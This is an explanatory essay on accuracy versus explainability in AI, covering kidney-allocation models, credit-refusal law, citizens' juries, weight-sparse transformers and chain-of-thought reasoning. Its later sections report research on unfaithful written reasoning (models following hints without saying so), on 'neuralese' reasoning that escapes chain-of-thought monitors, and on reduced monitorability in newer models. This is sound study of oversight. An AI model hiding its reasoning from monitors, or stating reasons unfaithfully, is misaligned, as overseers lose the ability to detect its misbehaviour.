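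Rudin attributes the B that Breiman gave trees for prediction partly to CART, which chooses one split at a time and never searches for the best tree overall. A test by Billa and colleagues counts against this explanation. They used a method that does search for the best small tree. It took about a hundred times as long to train as ordinary trees and produced smaller trees, but it predicted slightly less well. The researchers limited its final training run to five minutes on one processor core, so a longer search might do better.

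### Deciding where to offer a kidney

Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026), in *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, measured how much accuracy is lost by using an interpretable model for a decision where a mistake can waste an organ. When American organisations recover a kidney from a dead donor, they offer it to compatible patients in order of priority. Nearly 30% of the kidneys recovered in 2023 never reached a patient, and many of them deteriorated while the organisations worked down the list. An organisation can depart from the list to find a patient faster for a hard-to-place kidney, but then it passes over patients with a stronger claim.

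The researchers trained models on 100,674 kidneys to estimate p, the chance that one of the first 100 offers would succeed, and tested them on 21,574 others. Keeping to the list has an expected harm of 1 − p, for the risk that nobody takes the kidney in time. Leaving the list has an expected harm of βp, where β is how bad it is to pass over patients needlessly, compared with risking the loss of a usable kidney. Leaving is less harmful when p is below 1/(1 + β). The researchers set β at 0.5, which puts the threshold at two-thirds. For a kidney with a 60% chance of early acceptance, the expected harm is then 0.4 on the list and 0.3 off it, so the kidney leaves the list. It would stay if β were set at 1, which gives more weight to the order of the list.

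The recommendations came from two readable models, a single decision tree and a set of 80 rules taken from a random forest. Each gave a range for p and made a recommendation only if the whole range lay on one side of two-thirds. For example, a rule for scarred kidneys with poor quality scores gave a range of 3% to 7%, so those kidneys left the list. Another rule gave 49% to 71%, which includes the threshold, so the model abstained. If one model abstained, the other decided. If both abstained or they contradicted each other, the system deferred the case. In practice a person would review deferred cases, but in the study XGBoost, a black-box model, decided them.

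The readable rules were used for 93.5% of the test kidneys and XGBoost for the rest. The average cost per decision was 0.143, 9.1% higher than the 0.131 when XGBoost was used for every kidney. A fully readable system might have a higher average cost still. No doctors took part, so the study can't show how well people would have handled the cases left to XGBoost.

The two readable models agreed on 79.4% of the kidneys, and on those they did almost as well as XGBoost. About two-thirds of their shortfall relative to XGBoost came from the 14.2% that only one of them decided, and XGBoost also did worse on those kidneys. Of the remaining 1,393, both models abstained on 1,043 and they disagreed on 350. XGBoost was right about 70% of these, compared with 85% of the kidneys on which the readable models agreed. Uncertain cases were most common among kidneys of middling to poor quality.

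As in the tests of the pneumonia models, these figures count a decision as right if it matches what happened in the past. Because the rules were readable, Pollack and colleagues could have an AI agent compare all 113 with medical research. The agent recommended keeping 62, sending 43 to doctors and reversing 8. Six of the eight concerned kidneys with a sudden injury, which show high levels of creatinine, a waste product. The models had learned that such kidneys were hard to place, but recent studies of selected transplants suggest that many of them work well. Reversing those rules might therefore save kidneys but lower the measured accuracy. The agent chose its own literature and criteria, so doctors still need to check its recommendations.

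### What the gap means in 10,000 decisions

XGBoost was correct for 81.5% of the kidneys, and the mostly readable system for 80.2%. Multiplying the study's error rates by the share of each type of kidney gives the approximate number of errors in 10,000 decisions.

| Error | XGBoost | Mostly readable system |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps a hard-to-place kidney on the list | 770 | 870 |
| Takes an easily placed kidney off the list | 1,080 | 1,110 |
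| Total | 1,850 | 1,980 |

The readable system makes about 130 more errors. If a furniture shop used models with the same error rates to decide who gets a catalogue, the extra errors would waste some paper and postage. A lender that lost $5,000 on each extra error would lose about $650,000, which it could compare with what it expects to spend on complaints and lawsuits over refusals it can't explain.

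About 100 of the extra kidney errors leave a hard-to-place organ on the list, where it may go to waste. The test kidneys included 2,738 of reasonable quality that nobody had used. XGBoost would have flagged 2,079 of them for faster placement, 159 more than the readable system's 1,920. Flagging a kidney doesn't mean that a patient gets it, but someone waiting for a transplant could reasonably prefer XGBoost on these numbers. Pollack and colleagues think the readable system is worth the lost accuracy because people can inspect what it has learned. Whether they are right depends partly on how many bad rules an inspection would catch, which nobody has measured.

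### The case for a black box with explanations

Selbæk and Hammer (September 2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, also found a gap on general-purpose datasets, and their conclusion leans against Rudin's. Four types of black-box model had an average AUC of 0.917, compared with 0.900 for an additive model.

They then tested how much of a black box's behavior its explanations capture. For each feature, they drew a curve showing the effect that the explanations attributed to it. To predict a new case, they added up the curves' values, as in the pneumonia model. The predictions built from SHAP explanations had an AUC of 0.895, almost as high as the additive model's. They argue that someone who keeps the black box and explains it therefore gets the extra accuracy and loses little of what a readable model would have shown.

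Their other results weaken this argument. The SHAP curves reproduced about 80% of the variation in the black boxes' scores, and the LIME curves only 54%. Selbæk and Hammer attribute the black boxes' remaining advantage in AUC to combinations of features, which separate curves cannot show. The explanation therefore leaves out what made the black box more accurate. If the lender refused an applicant because of such a combination, the applicant would not learn of it. The additive model might also have narrowed the gap if it had included some pairs of features, as the pneumonia model did.

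The datasets covered subjects such as spam, wine quality and diabetes. The researchers excluded a credit dataset because most of its columns had only two values, which makes curves uninformative. They also accept that measuring fidelity cannot show whether people can contest a decision.

### What lenders owe a refused applicant

For lenders in the United States, the law decides part of this question. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles a refused applicant to the specific reasons. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, the lender generally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must either state the main reasons or say that the applicant can ask for them. Saying that the applicant's score was too low isn't enough. Under the official commentary, the reasons must be factors the lender actually scored, and the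 lender may not leave out a main one. Because the duty is in a statute, a regulator cannot abolish it by withdrawing guidance.

The commentary suggests a way to choose the reasons that suits a scorecard. The lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who barely passed, and reports the factors with the largest shortfalls. Suppose an applicant gets 10 points for years in her job, and people who barely passed average 25. If that 15-point shortfall is her largest, the letter lists her job history first.

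A model that combines several thousand decision trees doesn't award points for each factor, so a lender that uses one needs another way to find the reasons for its decisions. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) is part of a line of research on this problem. The law doesn't forbid black-box models, but a lender that relies on an unfaithful explanation risks sending applicants false reasons. Even true reasons can lack detail, because the commentary lets a lender write "length of residence" without saying how or why it counted against the applicant.

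European law requires a fuller explanation of how the decision was made. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22), which the EU Court of Justice decided in February 2025, a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people subject to such decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court held that the customer could demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to turn her data into the result. A complex formula would not be enough, because she could not understand it.

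The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the outcome. A company can work this out without a surrogate by running the black box again with altered data, and the answer will accurately describe the model. But many changes might have reversed the decision, and someone has to choose which to mention.

The assessment company had also argued that its method was a trade secret. The Court ruled that a company making this claim must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the secret against the person's right to an explanation. Member states may not decide that balance in advance with a law, like Austria's, that normally denies access whenever a trade secret is at risk.

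## Two citizens' juries: how the public weighed accuracy against explanation

American and European law entitles a refused borrower to an explanation, even if she would rather have had a more accurate decision. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) describes two citizens' juries in England, one in Coventry and one in Manchester, that considered this choice. A citizens' jury is a cross-section of the public that hears experts, discusses a policy question and votes on it. In February 2019, the 36 jurors spent five days deciding whether they would choose accuracy or explanation.

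The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, helped fund the juries. The government had asked it to work with the Alan Turing Institute, a national research centre, on guidance about explaining AI decisions to the people they affect.

### Three systems and four decisions

The organisers chose 18 jurors for each city from 451 applicants and paid them £500 each. The jurors roughly matched England's population in age, sex, ethnicity and education, and their views on automation were close to those in a national survey. They heard from a statistician and a data protection lawyer, then from a computer scientist who argued for accuracy and a professor of robot ethics who argued for explanation.

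For each decision, the jurors chose between three systems. As van der Veer and colleagues describe them, System A follows if-then rules written by experts. It is right 75% of the time, less often than a human expert, but anyone can trace its reasoning. System B is a random forest that is right 85% of the time, as often as a human expert. It can show which facts mattered but not how. System C is a deep neural network that is right 95% of the time, more often than human experts, but gives no explanation. The table shows how many jurors chose each system.

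| Decision | A: 75%, full explanation | B: 85%, partial explanation | C: 95%, no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a stroke from brain scans, symptoms and medical history | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Ranking patients for a kidney by their risk of rejecting it | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Choosing which job applicants to interview | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Choosing minor offenders for rehabilitation instead of court | 15 | 13 | 8 |

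### Why medicine and justice came out differently

On the medical decisions, jurors considered the harm a mistake could do. A missed stroke could kill, and a kidney that one patient's body rejected could have helped someone else. They saw less use for an explanation. One juror noted that stroke patients don't usually ask how doctors reached the diagnosis, and another compared getting a kidney to winning the lottery, where "you just need to know that you won".

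Jurors found more uses for explanations in recruitment and justice. A rejected applicant could learn what to improve, and an offender could learn what to work on during rehabilitation. Either could challenge a wrong reason, and an explanation might reveal prejudice in the data. Accuracy also seemed less valuable to them. Jurors doubted that a job has one best candidate, and one thought the criminal justice data was too subjective for accuracy to matter as much. Others disagreed, and one argued that System C would remove the biases of individual police officers.

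One explanation for the split is that jurors valued reasons when the person could act on them. This is a better explanation than the seriousness of the decision, which cannot account for the split because being taken to court is serious too. The ICO's *Project explAIn* (2019), an interim report on the juries, lists the ability to act on reasons among several factors, along with urgency, the scope for bias and whether the data come from a scientific process.

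Most jurors also cared less about explanations in situations where a human wouldn't normally give one, and only one juror thought AI should give one anyway. This standard depends on current human practice, so if doctors began to explain their diagnoses more fully, the same jurors might expect fuller explanations from the software.

### How much the votes show

The 36 jurors were a small sample, drawn from people who had answered an advertisement and could spare five days. The majorities on the medical questions were so large in both cities that a different 36 people would probably have voted much the same way. The result on the recruitment question is less certain, because Manchester's jurors split evenly, six for each system, while 14 of Coventry's 18 chose System B after hearing the same evidence.

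The way the organisers presented the decisions may have favoured accuracy. The juror who mentioned the lottery was thinking of a patient who gets a kidney, but the system would also move patients with a high risk of rejection down the list, and they might well want to know why. The ICO accepts that its questions may have led jurors to think about the majority for whom a decision is right. At later ICO meetings, some people from industry asked whether jurors would have given up explanations so readily if they had imagined receiving the wrong diagnosis.

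The witnesses differed too. A patient waiting for a kidney spoke about transplants, and a stroke charity's support worker spoke about strokes. For the other two decisions, the jurors heard from a recruiter and criminal justice experts, but not from a rejected applicant or a defendant.

A larger problem is that the organisers invented the accuracy figures to make the choices clear. In 1,000 stroke cases, System A would make 250 mistakes and System C 50, a difference of 200. In the previous section's study of kidney offers, the mostly readable system made only about 13 more mistakes per 1,000 than the black box. A juror who rejected 200 extra mistakes in return for an explanation might have accepted 13. The medical votes are therefore weak evidence of what jurors would choose when a readable model is nearly as accurate as a black box.

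By the same reasoning, the votes for System A in criminal justice are stronger evidence, because 15 jurors wanted a full explanation even if it meant losing that much accuracy. But they may not have believed the loss was real. One juror doubted that AI could detect anything as abstract as a person's potential to reoffend, and someone with that doubt has little reason to trust an accuracy figure of 95%.

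The organisers knew that some experts consider the trade-off artificial, but they kept it so that jurors would have to choose. Some of the executives the ICO consulted thought that organisations used technical difficulty as an excuse for not explaining decisions, when the real obstacle was cost. If they are right, many organisations are weighing explanation against cost, a trade-off the juries did not vote on.

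Van der Veer and colleagues conclude that a right to an explanation in all circumstances may not serve people's interests, and that the rules should vary by field. In later guidance, the ICO likewise tells organisations to consider the context. The votes are stronger evidence for varying the rules than for dropping explanations in medicine.

### What surveys add

Surveys reach more people than citizens' juries but give them less time to think. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 participants. In two of them, representative samples of 258 Americans and 246 Britons rated how important it was to be able to understand AI in various uses, from reviewing parole to organising photographs. The average rating was about 3.7 out of 5 in both countries. People rated it as more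 important when the stakes were high or when the system allocated something scarce.

However, under the same conditions of high stakes and scarcity, participants put accuracy first when they had to give some up to get an explanation. Asking people only whether they want explanations can therefore give a misleading picture of what they would choose. The same caution applies to a survey of 170 physicians that van der Veer and colleagues cite, in which 88% preferred explainable AI without having to accept less accuracy in return.

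Survey respondents and jurors agreed about kidney transplants, where organs are scarce and lives are at stake. They disagreed about justice, where the stakes were also high but 28 of the 36 jurors chose a less accurate system. Five days of discussion may have changed the jurors' minds, or "high stakes" may be too broad a category if it covers both strokes and prosecutions. Both groups also answered before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, when people had much less experience of using AI.

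### Whether proven accuracy is enough

A vote can show what most people prefer, but not what a decision-maker owes the person affected, which philosophers disagree about. In 2019 Alex John London argued for roughly the answer the jurors gave on strokes, that accuracy should come before explanation. He starts from the duty to prevent harm to patients. A less accurate system misses more disease and sends more people for unnecessary tests, so choosing it to get an explanation harms patients.

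He adds that medicine has never required explanations elsewhere. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they are still unsure why lithium stabilises mood. Explanations can also mislead. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would make breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials proved them wrong. London concludes that when doctors don't fully understand causes, they should rely on what careful testing shows to work.

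London's argument is weakest where it moves from an accurate system to healthier patients. Drug trials measure what happens to people who take the drug, while a model's accuracy usually measures how well it matches past records. The pneumonia network matched them well while probably treating asthma as protective. The argument works for an AI system that has passed a trial in use, but a score of 95% on old cases is weaker evidence than medicine has for aspirin.

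Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, challenges the same step for a different reason. In high-stakes settings a person usually makes the final decision, so the result depends on how that person uses the system. In an experiment he cites, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. They were right 55.5% of the time on their own and 53.9% with help from a system that was right 86% of the time, because they mostly kept their own answers when the system's were different.

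People can also trust a system too much. In another study that Buijsman cites, 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates with the help of AI. Recruiters whose system was 85% accurate did worse than those whose system was 75% accurate, apparently because they made less effort. The jurors saw the same figures for System B (85%) and System A (75%), so System B might have led to worse hiring.

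Buijsman expects explanations to help because a decision-maker who sees the reasons can check them. Explanations also help to correct mistakes afterwards, since a person may accept the facts in her file and still dispute the conclusion. But the evidence is thin, as showing people an explanation did little to improve their decisions in most of the experiments he cites. He replies that those explanations had not made the systems any easier to understand, and points to a few studies in which explanations designed for the task did reduce overreliance. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, published in the *Hastings Center Report*, is more hopeful and argues that approximate explanations can make doctors and AI more accurate together.

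Buijsman concedes that if an unexplained system leads to better results in practice, this line of argument gives no reason to reject it. He therefore adds a second argument that doesn't depend on results. People should be able to argue their own case, plan their lives and hold decision-makers to account. They need reasons to do that, even if the reasons wouldn't change any outcome, and no gain in accuracy can replace them. However, a hospital can't use this argument to decide how many more missed strokes to accept in return for explanations.

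His solution is to keep the AI away from the decision that needs explaining. For example, a health insurer can let an opaque system approve claims automatically, since nobody needs to contest an approval, and send the rest to an employee, who sees no score and must give her own reasons for any refusal. This works well for insurance claims, but it would not work for allocating kidneys or filling a shortlist with ten places, because choosing one person means that another goes without.

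### Why these conflicts are hard to negotiate

Accuracy and explanation have no common unit, so people can't split the difference between them as they could between two prices. A juror might be unable to say whether System A or System B is better for recruitment. If she thought they were equally good, any small improvement to one should make it the better choice. If engineers raised A's accuracy from 75% to 76% and she still couldn't choose, the two were not equal to begin with. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz considers two options incommensurable if neither is better than the other and one can improve without becoming the better of the two.

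The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that values can sometimes be compared without a common unit. For example, a very large gain in accuracy can clearly outweigh a trivial loss of explanation. In closer cases, she thinks two options can be "on a par", which is different from one being better or the two being equal. If she is right, two jurors could commit to different systems without either being mistaken, and more evidence would not bring them to agree.

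Petersen (2021), in *Ethical guidelines for the use of artificial intelligence and value conflict challenges*, also accepts that some conflicts have no single right answer, but admits that these are hard to tell from conflicts people have not yet thought through.

Unequal power makes agreement harder still. Petersen imagines a company whose software predicts reoffending more accurately than judges do. The company keeps the software's inputs secret to protect its profits and will not supply the software if it has to reveal them. This business decision forces the court to choose between accuracy and transparency, and the defendant, who has the most to lose, has no bargaining power.

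Organisations also tend to consult people after making the main choices. The jurors could pick one of three systems, but they could not reject all three or ask the health service to pay for better explanations. Kennedy, Steedman and Jones (2022), in *Researching Public Trust in Datafication*, argue that the experts and facilitators in a citizens' jury influence what it concludes. They include themselves, since two of the three were the expert witnesses for a one-day jury they ran. They still think such juries are worth holding, because jurors form a shared view that interviews cannot capture.

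### Ways of settling a conflict

In *Medical AI, Categories of Value Conflict, and Conflict Bypasses*, Victor and Bélisle-Pipon reviewed 115 papers on values in medical AI and found 44 conflicts between values. The most common, between accuracy and transparency, came up in 16 papers. They describe two ways to avoid choosing between values, each of which works only in some cases. If people want an explanation only so that someone is accountable, a hospital may be able to provide accountability in another way, such as by naming the person responsible. Designers can also offer settings, so that a navigation aid for people with dementia puts safety first for one user and allows more freedom for another. Individual settings don't help when a decision affects everyone together, as with a shared waiting list.

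If the conflict remains, an organisation can rank the values. If it puts accuracy first, it would choose System C for all four of the jurors' decisions, and if it puts explanation first, it would choose System A. Neither rule accounts for the differences between the decisions that the jurors thought important. Petersen found no detailed ranking of values in the literature on AI ethics. He considers a single supreme value, such as well-being, but expects people to keep disagreeing about what well-being is and which system would increase it.

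Weighing allows compromise. Sanderson, Schleiger and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Ethics Trade-offs in Implementing Responsible AI*, describe a method that gives each option a weighted score. If w is the weight on accuracy, and each value runs from 0 to 1, then

score = w × accuracy + (1 − w) × explanation

Among the jurors' systems, A gets 0 for accuracy and 1 for explanation, and C gets the reverse. B, the jurors' favourite for recruitment, is halfway between them in accuracy, so it gets 0.5. Whether B wins would depend on the score for its partial explanation, which nobody knows how to measure. If that score is 0.6, B wins when accuracy and explanation have equal weight, with 0.55 against 0.5 for each of the others. If it is 0.4, B cannot win whatever the weights are.

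Sanderson and colleagues also describe a more cautious way to weigh values, borrowed from medical ethics. Anyone who overrides a value must have stronger reasons for overriding it than for upholding it, a realistic chance of achieving their aim and no morally better alternative. They must also override the value as little as possible, limit the harm and treat those affected impartially. These conditions rule out careless trade-offs, but two teams can meet all of them and still choose differently.

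A threshold sets a minimum accuracy instead of assigning weights. A hospital could require any system to be at least as accurate as a human expert, then pick the one that is easiest to explain. With a minimum of 85%, it would choose System B for every decision, and with a minimum of 90% it would choose System C. The hospital would still have to justify the number. Accuracy above the minimum also doesn't count under this rule, even though moving from B to C would prevent 100 mistakes in every 1,000 stroke diagnoses.

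Petersen prefers deliberation, in which everyone affected is heard before a democratic body decides. This can make a decision legitimate even if it was not the only right one. Deliberation does not guarantee agreement, as Manchester's three-way tie on recruitment shows. Victor and Bélisle-Pipon repeat another objection, that people do not always value what they ought to. A majority could vote to give up an explanation that a minority needs.

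The remaining option is to abandon the project, as a council of welfare recipients urged when Amsterdam consulted it about a fraud-detection model. Petersen rejects this as a general rule, because almost every use of AI involves some conflict between values. Whether to abandon a particular project depends on what would happen without the system. In a hospital with no stroke specialist on duty, an emergency doctor would often make the diagnosis, and would be less accurate than a specialist.

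## Large language models designed to be readable

A hospital that wants its stroke diagnoses explained can consider a simpler system, but a company building a chatbot has no simpler alternative, since even Rudin accepts that very large neural networks dominate work on language. A large language model is one of these networks, and it repeatedly predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its predictions depend on billions of weights, numbers that set how strongly one part of the network affects another. Training adjusts the weights automatically, so nobody decides what any of them is for.

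Developers can try to build a network whose workings people can trace, but building one is slow and expensive. They can also read the reasoning that many models write out before answering. This takes very little effort, but the written reasoning may not match how the model reached its answer.

### Forcing most weights to zero

In an ordinary, or dense, network, each neuron connects to thousands of others, and most neurons seem to serve several unrelated functions. A common explanation is superposition, in which a network with too few neurons for all the concepts it uses spreads each concept across many of them. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to prevent this overlap by training small models with most of their weights forced to be zero. The models were trained on Python code and were otherwise close in design to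 GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model.

Training starts with every weight in use. Each step adjusts the weights in the standard way to improve the model's predictions, then keeps the largest weights in each part of the network and sets the rest to zero. The share kept usually shrinks over the first half of training, and in the sparsest models about 1 weight in 1,000 remains nonzero. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes the aim as building a network with many more neurons but only a few dozen connections for each. With so few connections, the model has little room to spread a concept across many neurons.

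### Tracing a circuit

To compare models, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing some code. For each task, a program searches for the smallest set of nodes (neurons and other small components) that the model needs to reach a loss of 0.15. The program removes a node by fixing its output at its average value, so that the output no longer depends on the text. A model that always gave the right continuation a probability of 86% would have a loss of about 0.15, since −ln 0.86 ≈ 0.15.

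The remaining nodes and the connections between them are the task's circuit, and the number of connections, or edges, is its size. A model's score is the geometric mean of its circuit sizes, where eᵢ is the number of edges for task i and a lower score is better:

score = (e₁ × e₂ × … × e₂₀)^(1/20)

Using the geometric mean limits the influence of a single very large circuit. For two circuits with 10 and 1,000 edges, the geometric mean is 100, while the ordinary average is 505.

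One task is to close quoted text in Python with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first layer, a "quote detector" neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and a "quote type classifier" is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head, a component that carries information from earlier tokens to the current one, uses the detector to find the opening mark. It then copies the classifier's value to the end of the text, where its sign determines which mark the model produces.

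The model could still do the tasks after the researchers removed everything except the circuits, but it did far worse when they removed only the circuits. These circuits are parts of the model itself, whereas a surrogate only has to imitate a black box's outputs.

Another circuit revealed a fault, as the readable pneumonia models had. The circuit tracks whether a list in the code is inside another list by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the text so far. In a simplified example, two open brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, and one gives 0.1. In a list of 40 tokens, two open brackets give only 0.05, so a long nested list looks like a flat one. The researchers predicted that the model would close long nested lists wrongly, and it did. Dense models of similar ability, which nobody could read, made the same mistake, so studying the sparse model had exposed an error in them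 too.

These are favourable examples. The team interpreted only three circuits by hand, chose them because they looked simple, and spent about a working day on each. The main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the circuit uses 9 of them. The main components of the bracket circuit have 283, and the parts that the researchers left out of their description have another 1,217. The researchers doubt that anyone could trace this circuit without already knowing the task. A weight can also belong to many circuits and do something different in each. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, a 2026 follow-up, examined weights one at a time and found a substantial fraction of the nonzero ones interpretable.

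### What the sparse models cost

Gao and colleagues compared circuit size with capability, measured by how well each model predicts the next token of Python code. Among models with the same total number of weights, setting more of them to zero gives smaller circuits and worse predictions. A sparse model's circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in a dense model that predicted about equally well.

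Larger models improve the trade-off between explainability and performance. If the total number of weights, N, grows while the number of nonzero weights, L₀, stays the same, circuits get smaller and predictions get better. The same number of connections can then go in more possible places (recording which weights are nonzero takes on the order of L₀ log N bits), and each neuron has fewer of them.

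So far this has worked only for small models. The team found it hard to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. A sparse model also needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as a dense model of equal ability. By comparison, a mostly readable system for kidney offers lost only a little accuracy.

Better engineering could make sparse models more efficient, but Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to be as efficient as dense ones, or to match the leading models. They hope sparse models can reach the level of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, replying to Leo Gao's forum post about the work (2025), asked how the method could scale to something like a model's high-level goals, which presumably involve far more than two neurons.

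Researchers could also use a sparse model to study a dense one. The team trained the two side by side, with "bridges" that translate the internal activity of one into that of the other. Changing the quote type in the sparse model and translating that change into the dense model made the dense model much more likely to produce the wrong quotation mark. A similar test on another task had a weaker effect. Both tests used a dense model with only four layers.

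The extra computing may also be unnecessary. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition and can now understand most neurons in ordinary models with up to trillions of weights. In one type of image model, the share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost zero to 99–100% after ordinary design improvements. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, presents the overall claim as a working hypothesis. In a forum reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that outsiders can't tell whether it holds for companies' models with secret designs. Even if it does, knowing what each neuron responds to is only a first step toward explaining how millions of them produce an answer together.

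### Reading the reasoning a model writes

Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, explains that models write out their reasoning because they can do only a limited amount of computation before producing each token. To solve a harder problem, a model writes down an intermediate result, which becomes part of the input for the next step. Researchers call this text the chain of thought. Because the model already produces it to get better answers, people can read it without changing the network or training it further.

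The text can also be expected to be informative when a model can't solve a problem without writing down the steps, because the steps then have to carry information that the answer depends on. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two 2025 studies which found that when a model needs written reasoning to perform well, the reasoning tends to be faithful, meaning that it matches how the model reached its answer. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that reading a model's reasoning can reveal misbehaviour far better than looking at its actions and outputs alone.

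*Monitoring monitorability* measures how much a reader can learn from the text by multiplying the share of bad cases the reader flags by the share of good cases the reader passes. A reader who flags 90% of the bad cases and passes 80% of the good ones scores 0.72, while a reader who flags everything scores 0.

Text that people can follow may still be unfaithful to how the model reached its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes an experiment in which reordering the options in multiple-choice questions lowered models' accuracy by up to 36%. The written reasoning never mentioned the order and justified whichever option the model had picked. Other researchers put a hint in the question, and models often followed the hint without mentioning it. A refused borrower who read reasoning like this could be as badly misled as one whose reasons came from a surrogate.

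Researchers can test whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning by altering that reasoning. They cut it short, insert a mistake or paraphrase it, then see whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the model probably didn't depend on that text. Some models reach the right answer despite errors in their written steps, and some keep writing long after the answer is settled. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews such tests and reports that the results depend on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning. One study found that models trained to reason were much more faithful than others, but it used only one kind of hint.

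Even when a model's stated reasoning is faithful, it is incomplete. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) found in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that a model can put only a limited set of its internal representations into words, while much more processing goes on automatically.

### Models trained to give true or false explanations

With most models, nobody knows the real reason for an answer, so nobody can be certain whether an explanation is true. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by choosing the reasons themselves. They trained 720 copies of a small language model to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten facts about each case. Each copy learned its own decision tree that used one to four of the facts.

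A third of the copies learned only to make decisions. Another third also learned to add a true explanation after each decision, and the rest learned to add a false one that cited facts the tree didn't use. An AI agent then saw ten of a model's decisions, worked out a rule and used it to predict 90 more. Some agents also saw the model's explanations or the output of a tool that examines the model's internal workings. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions.

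| What the agent saw besides ten decisions | Model not trained to explain | Trained to explain truthfully | Trained to explain falsely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's explanations | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

True explanations helped more than any of the internal tools. False ones seem to have done slight harm. The drop from 75.0% to 73.1% is within the margin of error, but agents that read false explanations also put the irrelevant facts into their rules more often than expected by chance. They did this even though they could have checked the explanations against the ten decisions.

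Relevance patching, which estimates how much each fact affected the answer, helped whether the explanations were true, false or absent. Circuit tracing, which tries to follow the computation through the network, gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on how much any such tool can help:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(½ × I)

Here I is the information about the model's next decision that the tool's output adds to the known decisions, the explanation and the new case. If a true explanation has already revealed the whole rule, I is zero and the tool can't improve the prediction. If I is 0.02, the tool can add at most 10 percentage points.

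The explanations in this study came after the answer, so they are closer to a refusal letter than to the reasoning a model uses to solve a problem. The rules were also far simpler than anything a chatbot does. Even so, when a tree used four facts, every method was right only 57% to 61% of the time, compared with about half for guessing.

### The price of keeping reasoning legible

Plain English is an inefficient way for a model to pass information to itself. A developer can get more performance from a smaller, cheaper model by letting it compute more before each token, which reduces how much it needs to write down. Researchers use "neuralese" to mean reasoning that happens entirely inside the network, in a form people can't reliably read.

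In September 2026 the news site *The Information* reported that OpenAI had taken a step in this direction by using a technique called recurrent depth in its Astra model. Hashim recounts that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, did not deny this but replied that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023. If so, Astra still has to write down much of its reasoning on hard problems. Some safety researchers object to sacrificing even a little legibility for performance, because they want a norm that no company does so. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's own documentation as reporting that Astra's written reasoning reveals less about misbehaviour than that of earlier models.

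Giving up one technique would not be enough to keep written reasoning informative. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) studied how well models solve problems without writing anything down and how far they can control what their written reasoning contains. Some changes in architecture improved unwritten reasoning, but so did getting better at predicting text. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, and training on text from other models can both increase control over the written reasoning. The researchers accept that their measures are imperfect, but they expect written reasoning to become less informative as models improve. A developer might give up recurrent depth to prevent this, but is unlikely to choose a model that predicts text less well.

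### How far full explanation has got

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote of the "tantalizing possibility" that researchers could understand the inner workings of AI before it became overwhelmingly powerful. For years the company's interpretability team aimed to explain neural networks completely, by breaking them into understandable parts and describing how the parts interact. This proved difficult. In December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that the team had moved most of its effort to work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A year earlier, Smith and colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that a team at Google DeepMind had already turned away from ambitious reverse engineering.

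The change of course by two leading teams is fairly strong evidence that nobody will fully explain a large model soon. It is weaker evidence that the goal is impossible, because Lindsey also gives reasons for the change that are unrelated to feasibility. Anthropic needed to investigate cases where its models had misbehaved, and it worried that written reasoning was becoming less informative. Its Claude Mythos 5.2 model is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps.

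Translating a model's internal activity into text has worked better. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model together. One copy describes a set of internal activity values in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the values from the description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so descriptions that leave out too much score badly.

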